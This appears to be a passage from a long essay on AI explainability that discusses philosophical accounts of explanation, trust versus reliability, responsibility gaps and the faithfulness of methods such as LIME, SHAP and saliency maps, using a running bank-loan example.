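Zednik uses "why" in a special sense, in which people answer a why-question by relating the system's behaviour to features of the world. He illustrates this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks showed sunny weather and all those of enemy tanks showed clouds, so the network had learned to give the right answers by recognising the weather. To discover this, one has to compare what the network responds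 to with what is in the photographs. Zednik concludes that for many people, making a system transparent involves "looking out" at its environment rather than inside it.

Zednik assigns questions to roles too neatly, though. He holds that applicants need answers to why-questions but not what-questions, partly because the bank owns the processes that manipulate their data. The applicant who wants to know whether the model would approve her with $15,000 is asking what it does with a certain input. She can ask this without caring about the bank's data structures, and her plan for the next two years depends on the answer. The roles are a good guide to what people usually need, but a bank should also ask what each person intends to do with the explanation.

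### Different accounts of explanation

People can disagree about what an explanation should contain even when its audience and the aspect it addresses are fixed. Beisbart (2022) observes in *Philosophy of science at sea* that what interpretability is depends on what explanation and understanding are, which philosophers of science have long debated. The modern debate began in 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one law. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) lists five later families of theory and classes all except causal realism as pragmatic.

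On a causal account, the bank explains the refusal by identifying the process that produced it. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist version, an explanation should also show how the outcome would have differed if the factors behind it had been different. The second bank's letter gives only one case, approval at $14,000, and leaves out the refusal at $15,000, so on Woodward's account the explanation is shallow, though not false. Buijsman makes a related point about heatmaps, which highlight the areas of an image that were important to the model but don't show why they were important.

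The computer scientist Tim Miller concluded from a 2019 review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science that people's why-questions are usually contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another. A correct explanation can therefore answer a question that the addressee did not ask. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the answer could be her low balance. But if she asks why it refused her rather than a colleague with the same income and balance, the answer must be their difference in age, because age is the model's only other input.

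The philosopher Andrés Páez shifts the emphasis from explanation to understanding. According to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, he argues that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, but that people can understand the systems by other means, such as simpler models of how they function. A loan officer might learn more from a ten-branch approximation of the bank's model than from the model itself. But the approximation will sometimes give a different result from the model, so a pragmatic account must limit how far an explanation may depart from the truth to be easy to follow.

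Erasmus and colleagues reject Páez's premise. They argue that neural networks, however complex, are already explainable in the same way as any other scientific phenomenon. If someone deduces an event from a law and some facts, then replaces the law with a hundred narrower laws that together imply it, the deduction becomes much harder to follow but remains valid. Similarly, a description of a mechanism with a million parts is still a description of a mechanism. They say that complexity reduces understanding, and that much of the demand for explainability is a demand for explanations that are easier to understand. They reserve "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

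In the loan case, the argument implies that a bank with access to its own model always has an explanation. It could print the applicant's data and every branch the model used, and the refusal would follow from these with certainty. A rule in one bank's software may not count as a law of nature, but the mechanical accounts of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues also use do not require laws.

The argument succeeds for "explanation" in this sense, but this sense is of little use in a rule for banks. Every bank that kept a copy of its model would pass, so explainability would not meet the first condition of the working test, which requires that some systems not count as explainable. Chazette and colleagues' definition avoids this result because it includes the addressee's understanding. The printout may explain the refusal to a developer but not to the applicant. Still, given Erasmus and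 colleagues' argument, a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to have an explanation, only that it has not found one that a certain group can understand. Such an explanation may be very hard to find, and Bohlender and Köhl accept that some things may be impossible to explain to some groups.

### Explanations serve different purposes

In a 2024 article whose abstract Paderborn University reproduces, the philosopher Suzana Alpsancar and three colleagues criticise the slogans "Good AI is explainable AI" and "Only explainable AI is good AI". They argue that explanations are not always useful, appropriate or in demand, and that explainability is not a value in itself. ScioWire's summary of the article, *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, lists four kinds of purpose: explanations can help developers debug a system, researchers gain knowledge, companies satisfy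 users, and organisations meet ethical, political or legal demands.

These purposes can conflict. A bank that wants satisfied customers has reason to send a short, friendly letter that nobody disputes, while someone who wants to help customers contest a decision has reason to include the details most likely to provoke a dispute, such as the exact income figure the bank used. Both could call their letters successful. Deters, Droste and Schneider (2023) hold in *A Means to what End?* that how to evaluate an explanation depends on its intended goals.

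Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe the main aim of explainability methods as satisfying the interests, expectations and demands of the people concerned. But an applicant who demands the facts from a bank may be satisfied with less, so satisfying her does not always mean meeting her demand. The catalogue that Chazette and colleagues compiled from the literature shows how broad the possible goals are, listing 57 qualities of a system that explainability may affect. Explainability can improve auditability and fairness, but also persuasiveness and customer loyalty. For some other qualities, the literature reports both positive and negative effects. For example, explanations can help users make more accurate decisions, but can also lead them to agree with incorrect suggestions.

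One could reply to Alpsancar and colleagues that explanations also matter for their own sake, because an institution that refuses someone without giving a reason fails to respect her as a person, even if the refusal is correct and she could do nothing about it. That may be a good reason to give her an explanation, but it doesn't determine what the explanation should contain. Even a polite letter with little information might seem to be enough. To choose between two letters, the bank still has to know what the applicant should be able to do after reading them.

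### One refusal and four readers

Suppose the second bank sends its letter to the 32-year-old applicant, the loan officer, an auditor and the model's developer. The letter recommends a balance of $14,000, and everything in it is true.

The applicant wants recourse. The letter gives her that if she can borrow $10,000 from her parents today, but not if she plans to save it by the age of 34, because the model would reject her at that age even with the money.

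The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the model. The letter identifies an acceptable consideration, the applicant's savings. But if the applicant mentions that she keeps another $20,000 at a different bank, the officer needs to know that the model considers only age, income and the balance in her current account, so it cannot have counted this money. A list of the three inputs would help the officer more than the letter does.

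The auditor, who is looking for unjustified patterns, might not find them even with a thousand such letters. Each could correctly recommend a higher balance without revealing that the model approves some applicants at 32 and refuses them at 34. The auditor needs a table of the model's outputs for many combinations of age, income and balance, which would be of little use to an applicant who wanted to know what to do next.

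To repair the model, the developer has to find the branches that cause the refusal at $15,000, and perhaps the few unusual records the model learned them from. A complete printout of the branches would serve this purpose. If the bank sent the applicant the same printout, she would get far more information than the letter contains but would probably understand less.

### Relative to an addressee, but not subjective

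One objection to the relational definition is that it seems to make explainability a matter of opinion. If a system can be explainable to one person and not to another, a bank can answer any complaint by saying that the complainant was the wrong reader. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, identifies the ambiguity behind this objection, which is that people use "transparency" sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of those who want to know something about it. On the relational definition, explainability depends on both.

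A standard can be relative without being subjective. Whether a doorway is wide enough depends on the wheelchair that has to pass through it, and anyone can measure both. Sokol and Flach tie explainability to a selected group and its background knowledge. They note that everyone can see an object fall from a table, but how well an observer understands the event depends on how much physics they know. An observer's knowledge of physics can itself be tested.

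Bohlender and Köhl add two safeguards. They refer to representative members of a group, who have its typical knowledge and abilities, so one driver who cannot read maps does not show that the accident symbol explains nothing to drivers. They also distinguish understanding from the mere feeling of having understood. An applicant who says the letter was perfectly clear, but then predicts that the model will approve her at $15,000, is wrong about the model. Chazette and colleagues suggest measuring understanding with questionnaires or usability tests. Given Bohlender and Köhl's distinction, a questionnaire should have applicants predict the model's decisions in new cases, not just ask whether they found the letter helpful.

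Success at a task can also be misleading evidence of understanding. Bohlender and Köhl point out that an engineer who receives a finished bug fix can repair the program without understanding what was wrong. Similarly, an applicant who deposits $10,000 and gets her loan may have learned nothing about the model beyond the one case in the letter. A test of her understanding has to include cases that aren't in the letter.

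The group still has to be chosen. A bank could name people with finance degrees as the intended readers of its letter, which would exclude most of its applicants, and no experiment can show that it should have chosen differently. The choice depends on what the bank owes to whom, and the bank has an interest in the answer. Once someone has chosen the group, whether its members understand the letter is a matter of fact. If the bank waits to see who understood the letter and then declares them the intended readers, it is doing what Stevenson's second speaker did with "culture".

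## How does explainability differ from trustworthiness and responsibility?

The second bank could stop calling its system explainable and advertise it as trustworthy or responsible instead. Public bodies often prefer these words. The EU guidelines that include explicability as a principle are titled *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and India's policy is titled *Towards Responsible AI for All*. Explainability can be a substantive criterion only if it requires something that these broader words do not.

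### Words for agents and words for things

People can rely on a machine, but it is less clear that they can trust one. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares three philosophical accounts of trust. On all three, someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the person will do it, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they fail. The rational account requires nothing more, so trust is a prediction and the trusted person's motives do not matter. The affective account also requires the trusted person to have goodwill towards the person who trusts them. The normative account requires the trusted person to be committed to doing what they ought to do, and only someone who can take the blame for failing can make that commitment.

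Ryan argues that AI can satisfy only the rational account, and that this account describes reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women may find him reliable without trusting him, and if he began to mistreat them, he would disappoint them but not betray them. Disappointment is also the appropriate response to a broken lift. The EU's expert group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, as well as its designers and the organisations that use it. Ryan objects only to trusting the technology.

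Other philosophers have extended his argument to every label that attributes a moral quality of agents to AI, including "responsible AI", "ethical AI" and "caring AI". They consider such labels category mistakes. A model that harms someone is not irresponsible either, because it is not the kind of thing that could have acted responsibly. The mistake may also do practical harm. A customer who blames the model may overlook the people who built it badly or used it carelessly. A company that wants customers to trust its product has an incentive to make it seem human, since humanlike features often increase trust. Customers may even feel betrayed by a product that is incapable of loyalty. These philosophers concede that nobody had tested whether the labels themselves have such effects.

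One proposal is to describe the technology in words that fit artefacts, such as "reliable", "safe", "explainable" and "sustainable", and to keep the moral words for people and organisations. A safe gun, for instance, is one that does not misfire. Policymakers would then ask companies to be trustworthy *about* AI instead of asking for trustworthy AI. The title of President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, came close to this with the phrase "trustworthy development and use" of AI, although the order's text also referred to "trustworthy AI systems".

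The change of wording helps show who is at fault in the loan example. If the applicant comes back with $15,000 and the second bank refuses her again, the bank has let her down, because it sent her a target without checking the model's results above it. The model has not broken a promise, since it would always have given that result for those figures.

### Five meanings of "trustworthy AI"

Not everyone who uses the phrase means to credit a machine with motives. Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, finds that "trustworthy AI" runs together at least five meanings:

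- people trust that the technology works properly and safely;
- the technology deserves the trust of the people who use or encounter it;
- those people see it as trustworthy;
- those people experience it as trustworthy;
- the technology deserves everyone's trust.

Seeing or experiencing a system as trustworthy is a state of the audience. A company could bring it about by advertising, without changing the system, just as a confidence trickster can win trust he does not deserve. Describing a system in these terms is useful as rhetoric because a company can present evidence that customers trust its product and leave readers to infer that the product deserves that trust.

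However, Stix's history of the phrase complicates the case for replacing it. The EU's expert group defined a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust, and the ethical part alone contained seven requirements, including transparency. Stix considered the EU the only governmental body that had tied its preferred term to clear and verifiable requirements. Others then adopted the phrase without the requirements. The G20's 2019 principles did not define it, and a 2020 US executive order used it in the title but never made it concrete. In a footnote, Stix adds that people also use "explainability" for different things, often without a clear reference point. "Explainable" may not imply that a machine is an agent, but it is no more precise than "trustworthy" until someone specifies the explanation's addressee, aspect and purpose.

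Stix also observes that "responsible AI" most often refers to the people who develop and deploy systems, and to what they do. The phrase is then a loose way of saying "responsible development of AI" and involves no category mistake. But a member of the public who sees only the label cannot tell that it is meant this way.

### Trusting a rope and explaining to a person

Some philosophers think that people can trust things. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can take towards a rope. Ryan discusses a weaker proposal from Mark Coeckelbergh, that people have a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings, and replies that such trust is misplaced. A regulator does not have to settle this dispute, because even on Nguyen's account the climber should trust the rope only if it is strong enough. Someone should therefore test the rope, and the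 ordinary word for what the test establishes is "reliable".

A more serious objection is that explainability is not a property of an artefact alone. On the relational definition, it depends on what the addressee knows and on who gives the explanation, possibly an employee of the bank. The contrast between words for people and words for things then seems too simple. But an artefact's explainability can depend on people without the artefact having the qualities of a person. Reliability is relative too, since a chatbot may reliably produce fluent English and still be an unreliable source of facts.

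Explainability still differs from trustworthiness in the evidence needed to assess it. An auditor can test whether applicants understand a model's decisions, or how often its predictions come true, without attributing any motive to the model. The bank's trustworthiness depends partly on its motives, for instance on whether it would still send accurate letters if nobody checked them.

### Explainable but unfair, reliable but unexplained

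Suppose a bank uses a scorecard that adds 20 points for a balance above $5,000, adds 10 for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a foreign birthplace. Any applicant can work out her own score and see why the bank refused her, so the system is explainable on almost any definition. It is also discriminatory, and the bank acts irresponsibly by using it, however clearly it explains the result. The explanation still has some value to the applicant because it gives her evidence against the bank.

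Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a similar case, in which an algorithm allocates donor organs by legitimate and widely accepted factors but also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this algorithm perfectly would trust it less. By contrast, people trust paracetamol, like the aspirin in London's example, because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues conclude that understanding is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust.

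The sports-car rule shows that a demand for explainability cannot replace a demand for fairness. Buijsman replies to London that people expect reasons for decisions even if they do not need them for pills. The same reply can be made to the paracetamol example, and the philosophers' disagreement is about decisions.

### Reliance without explanation

London argued in 2019 that reliability should count for more than explanation in medicine. According to *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review in *BMC Medical Ethics* of the debate about decision support systems (DSS), London and others would require empirical evidence of a system's clinical performance. This requirement leaves open what counts as good evidence. The model that rated asthma patients as low-risk showed that accuracy on past cases is not enough.

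Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives a detailed answer that he calls computational reliabilism. In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it usually produces true outputs. The person need not know how the algorithm produced that particular output. Computational reliabilism began as an account of computer simulations, and *Grounds for trust* (2019) presented it as a way to gain knowledge from simulations that remain partly opaque.

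Durán groups the evidence for reliability under three headings. Technical performance includes error rates, the treatment of data, and validation against real cases. Scientific practice covers the expertise behind the algorithm and whether its categories agree with established knowledge. Social indicators include replication and debate among researchers.

Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still calls it unreliable. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no body of knowledge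 supports inferring it from the distance between a person's eyes. Explaining how the network works could identify the facial traits behind a score but would not show that anyone should believe the score.

This example counts against anyone who thinks that an explanation alone justifies an output. It is weaker evidence that explanations are unnecessary. Durán can dismiss the network quickly because he knows that its only input is a photograph and knows what it is supposed to predict. He grants in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could use one to show that the network ignores everything scientifically relevant. In less absurd cases, it may be hard to find out what a network ignores in any other way. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical systems, lists as one merit of explanations that they let users check whether a system relies on artefacts or noise in its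 training data. An explanation can therefore be part of the evidence that a system is reliable, and a reliabilist has no reason to exclude it.

Durán also accepts that no single set of indicators guarantees the reliability of every algorithm, and he does not say how to weigh indicators that conflict. Evidence of reliability may apply only in the setting where it was gathered. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and succeeded in the US market. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. A patient who is told that a system is reliable would need to know whether the evidence covers people like her.

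### Adding justification to reliability

Babic and colleagues propose that people can trust a model if it is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. Reliability alone is not enough because a system could reliably carry out an unfair rule. Like Krishnan, they separate what brings a decision about, which they call motivating reasons, from what justifies it, which they call normative reasons.

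Babic and colleagues think post-hoc explanations are supposed to give a model's motivating reasons but fail to do so. They think a patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should get normative reasons instead, for example that other patients need the organ more or are more likely to benefit from it. They are sceptical of leaving a machine to work out these reasons, so people would have to do it by moral argument.

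Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal court. An American appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without investigating what really moved the trial judge. But the comparison weakens Babic and colleagues' argument in two ways. First, an appeal starts from a record of the evidence and a set of stated reasons, which is far more than an opaque model provides. Second, the real cause of a decision sometimes does matter, since they admit in a footnote that a bribe would be relevant.

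As with a bribe, a hospital that did not know about the penalty for red sports cars might give a patient an excellent justification for a place on the list that actually resulted from the colour of his car. Statistics could reveal the penalty without anyone examining the model, but only if someone had recorded what the patients drove.

### Outputs that people can check

Whether someone needs an explanation may depend on whether they can verify the output independently, a distinction Robbins (2025) draws in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will confirm or refute it. A strange move in chess or Go proves good if it leads to a win. But nobody can verify that a hiring system picked the best candidate, because someone it rejected might have done better.

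Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value for either kind of output. A doctor who can order a biopsy already has control over the diagnosis. For hiring, people would have to evaluate the considerations behind the choice, and he doubts that post-hoc methods can reveal them. He sees scientific value in such methods, since an unexpected feature used to classify moles might suggest a testable hypothesis about skin cancer. When a decision must be interpretable, he recommends avoiding opaque models, which agrees with his earlier view of decisions that require an explanation.

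Machine-checked proofs are an example of outputs that people can accept without an explanation of how they were produced. An AI system writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a separate program checks every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem is true, whether or not anyone can follow how the system found the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. If she wants to know why the theorem holds, she can study the proof rather than the model. A language model that writes formal proofs is generative AI, which suggests a correction to Robbins, who places the products of generative AI among the outputs that nobody can verify. Whether an output can be verified depends on the particular output, not on the kind of system that produced it.

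Verification also tends to cover only some of a system's decisions. Doctors take biopsies of moles that look dangerous, so a patient whom the system wrongly clears may not find out until the cancer has spread. Similarly, a bank can see whether the applicants it approves repay their loans, but it never learns whether those it refuses would have repaid. Applicants mostly want explanations of refusals, which the bank cannot check against its repayment records.

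### Public reasons and double standards

Another reply to reliabilism comes from political philosophy, though Da Silva (2023) rejects it in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The argument is that people are entitled to reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, and that an institution cannot give such reasons unless its AI is explainable. A hospital with an accurate but opaque system would then be acting illegitimately. The argument relies on public reason, the idea that those who exercise public power must justify it by reasons that citizens can generally accept. Da Silva thinks the most plausible version demands only reasons why society permits a medical system, and that these do not require the system to be explainable.

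His answer works well for a program that reads scans, because patient and hospital both want an accurate diagnosis and trials can measure how accurate the program is. It works less well for decisions about loans or prison sentences, where the individual's interests may conflict with the institution's. A loan applicant could accept everything the bank says in defence of its model and still not know that a clerk had mistyped her income.

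*On the ethical and epistemological utility of explicable AI* (2022) argues that explicable algorithms in medicine improve direct contact between patients and physicians and, in the longer term, help medical science learn from practice.

Critics of explainability requirements also ask why machines should have to meet a standard that people often fail. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Zerilli and his colleagues would prefer explanations like those people give one another, in terms of aims and reasons, to descriptions of a system's inner architecture. Babic and colleagues similarly compare the human mind to a black box.

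In reply, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard and described situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Lending offers some reasons to agree with them. A loan officer's prejudice affects only the applicants she sees, but one model may decide every application the bank receives, so any flaw in it recurs each time. An auditor can also test the model on ten thousand invented applicants, which is hardly possible with a loan officer.

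If a model is not an agent, nobody wrongs it by demanding more of it than of a person. The concern about a double standard in that case is that it may harm people, for instance if a hospital rejects an accurate system because it cannot be explained and patients then receive worse diagnoses.

### How the medical literature divides

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review in *BMC Medical Ethics*, suggests that this debate is fairly evenly split. It covers 44 philosophical journal articles selected from 1,524 documents. In 17, the writers held that clinical systems must be explainable by default, through either post-hoc methods or a readable model. In the other 27, they rejected a default requirement, although in 10 of those they accepted that the need for explanation depends on context, such as the risk of the decision or how much of it the system automates.

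| Issue | Argument against a default requirement | Argument for one |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Less explainable models may perform better | Nobody has adequately demonstrated this trade-off |
| Comparison with other medicine | Doctors already use treatments that they cannot explain | The evidence for AI systems is more likely to mislead, and doctors can give at least some useful information about their decisions |
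| Bias | Post-hoc methods can make a biased decision look justified | Explanations help people to find and reduce bias |
| Consent | Patients need to know the risks and benefits, not the workings | Doctors and patients cannot properly share a decision if neither understands the recommendation |

These numbers show only where philosophers stand, and the reviewers may have missed relevant papers because they covered only English texts and had one person screen each abstract. Instead of explanations, many opponents require statistical validation and transparency about matters such as risks and benefits. The two sides therefore disagree largely about which information doctors and patients need. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* attributes the stalemate partly to a lack of empirical data and rejects the idea that one answer could fit every clinical system.

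### Who answers for a decision

A reliable system may still occasionally harm someone, who will want to know who is responsible. Ryan summarises Andreas Matthias's argument that traditional ways of assigning responsibility fail for machines that learn, because nobody has enough control over what they do. If it would be unjust to blame the developers, and the machine cannot take the blame, there is a responsibility gap. The victim can legitimately demand that someone answer for the harm, but nobody is a suitable target for that demand. Opacity makes such gaps more likely, because developers and users cannot foresee the outputs of a system they do not understand.

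Ryan rejects Matthias's conclusion. He thinks it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash on the grounds that its self-driving car's own decision-making was at fault. He welcomes liability if it makes companies more cautious about what they release. Liability closes the gap for compensation without any explanation, since a court could order a bank to pay for wrongful refusals even if nobody understood the model. But paying for a harm is different from being to blame for a decision, because blame normally requires that a person knew, or could have known, what they were doing.

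Kevin Baum and colleagues argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that closing a responsibility gap often requires a person to be directly responsible for each decision that a system supports. In their view, this person must have an explanation of the system's recommendation to be responsible, and explanations that give reasons are especially suitable. The need for an explanation is clearest when the person's judgment differs from the recommendation.

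Suppose the loan officer would approve the applicant but the screen shows only "refuse". She cannot tell whether the model has detected something she missed or made a mistake. If she learns that the low balance was the reason, she can weigh it against the $20,000 the applicant keeps at another bank, and answer for her decision to overrule the model. Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, writes more generally that explanations allow people to justify their actions, which enables them to take responsibility and so preserves meaningful human control.

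Opponents of requiring explainability by default propose other ways to keep someone responsible. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reports Kempt and Nagel's suggestion that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system should ask another doctor for a second opinion. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors need only be justified in what they do, and that a sufficiently reliable system provides that justification. A second opinion may well settle how to treat the patient, but it does not show whether the system made an error that it will repeat with the next patient. Durán and Jongsma's reliability condition is harder for a loan officer to meet, because the bank has no record of whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

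Reason-giving explanations help to close the gap only if they give the reason that produced the recommendation. If the model refused the applicant mainly because of her age, but the screen shows her balance as the reason, the officer may find this plausible and uphold the refusal. The officer then appears to have made an informed decision, and the bank can blame the officer if the applicant complains. The fault belongs to the people who supplied the false explanation, which the officer could not have detected by reading the screen more carefully.

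## Can anyone check that an explanation is true of the model?

A loan officer cannot tell from her screen whether the displayed reason produced the model's recommendation. To find out, someone has to compare the explanation with the model. The explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it accurately describes how the model produces its output.

Faithfulness is separate from both correctness and plausibility. If the model refused an applicant a loan because a clerk had mistyped her income, a faithful explanation would cite the low income, even though the figure is wrong. An explanation that cited a low balance would be plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model had refused her because of her age.

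### Matching the output or the calculation

One way to measure faithfulness is to build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and count how often their outputs match. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows that this measure can mislead, using a dispute about COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted COMPAS scores with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A model that uses race could therefore reproduce the scores of a program that uses only age and criminal history.

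Rudin shows that an imitation can agree with the original model in almost every case and still describe the wrong calculation. She does not establish that COMPAS ignores race, which would be hard to do while the company keeps the program secret. Whether an explanation needs to match the model's outputs or its calculation depends on what the person receiving it wants to know. A loan applicant who asks what balance would get her the loan needs an explanation that matches the outputs. If she suspects that the bank counts her birthplace against her, she needs to know which inputs the model uses.

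### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates a model only in the neighbourhood of a single case. It creates variants of the applicant's data, runs the model on each one and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the applicant. In symbols, the explanation is

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

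Here *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the bank's model. *G* is a set of simple models, such as weighted sums of a few inputs, and *g* is any one of them. The weight πₓ is larger for variants closer to *x*. ℒ measures how poorly *g* matches *f*. In the standard version, it is the sum of the squared differences between their outputs on the variants, each multiplied by that variant's weight. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity, such as using too many inputs. "Arg min" means choosing the *g* with the smallest total, and ξ(*x*) is the resulting explanation.

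LIME is therefore designed to match the model's outputs, but only for cases close to the applicant and only as well as a simple model can. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even for those cases, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest using the variants to estimate the fit and showing the user the estimate.

They also describe a case in which LIME exposed a real fault. A model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on test data, but LIME attributed one of its decisions to words such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Anyone with the training data could confirm these figures by counting, without trusting LIME.

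SHAP has a different starting point. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline such as the average score. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

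*F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs, possibly empty, that excludes *i*. Bars around a set mean the number of inputs in it, and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, with 0! equal to 1. The term *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The term in square brackets is the change in that output when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. So φᵢ is the average change from adding input *i*, taken over every possible order of adding the applicant's details.

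Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up the inputs' effects, only the SHAP formula has three properties. The shares account for the whole output (local accuracy). An absent input gets a share of zero (missingness). If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall (consistency). The theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP to other methods of dividing up a score, but it does not show that anyone can infer from the shares what the model would do with different inputs.

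### The same attribution for two different models

For example, suppose two models take the same two inputs, steady job and savings, each 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not. Model A multiplies the inputs and model B averages them.

| Job, savings | Model A (product) | Model B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

An applicant has both, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. Both models give her a score of 1. In model A, adding the first input changes nothing and adding the second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each input's share, averaged over the two orders, is 0.5. In model B, each input adds 0.5 in either order, so its share is also 0.5. The applicant's attribution is therefore the same for both models.

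If she then loses her job, her score is 0 under model A and 0.5 under model B. A bank that lends at scores of 0.4 or more would approve her only under model B. Checking SHAP's arithmetic would not reveal the difference, because the attribution is correct for both models.

The bank could instead report how far her score would fall if she lost each input on its own. The fall would be 1 for each input in model A and 0.5 for each in model B, so the report would differ between the models. But the numbers for model A would add up to 2, twice her score, which violates local accuracy. In this example, requiring the shares to add up to her score removes the information she needs.

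### Maps that ignore the model

Some explanation methods fail a more basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced a neural network's output. They reasoned that a method cannot be explaining what a network has learned if its maps look the same after that learning is erased.

In their first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

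GradCAM passed, as did plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a trained network. A third group, including integrated gradients, gave mixed results. The signs of the numbers in their maps changed, but the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, so someone judging by eye could have missed the problem.

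*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the first test depend on the images and the task. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed on artificial images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Results on ordinary photographs may differ because these usually have one prominent object, which a map may outline whatever the network has learned. Failing the first test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence for a method, since it rules out only one way for a map to be wrong.

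### When explanations disagree

A bank could apply several explanation methods to the same decision and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

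Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, one set of news texts and one set of images. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in roughly opposite orders. On the news texts, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings), but integrated gradients and another gradient-based method had a correlation of only 0.001. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people said they settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

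Two explanations can disagree and both be true. Suppose the second bank's model gives an applicant with a $14,000 balance an above-average score, but would lower her score for every dollar beyond that. Her balance may have helped her compared with the average applicant, so SHAP could give it a positive number. A gradient would be negative, because a slightly higher balance would hurt her. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so a bank that sends her one of them should also say what it measures.

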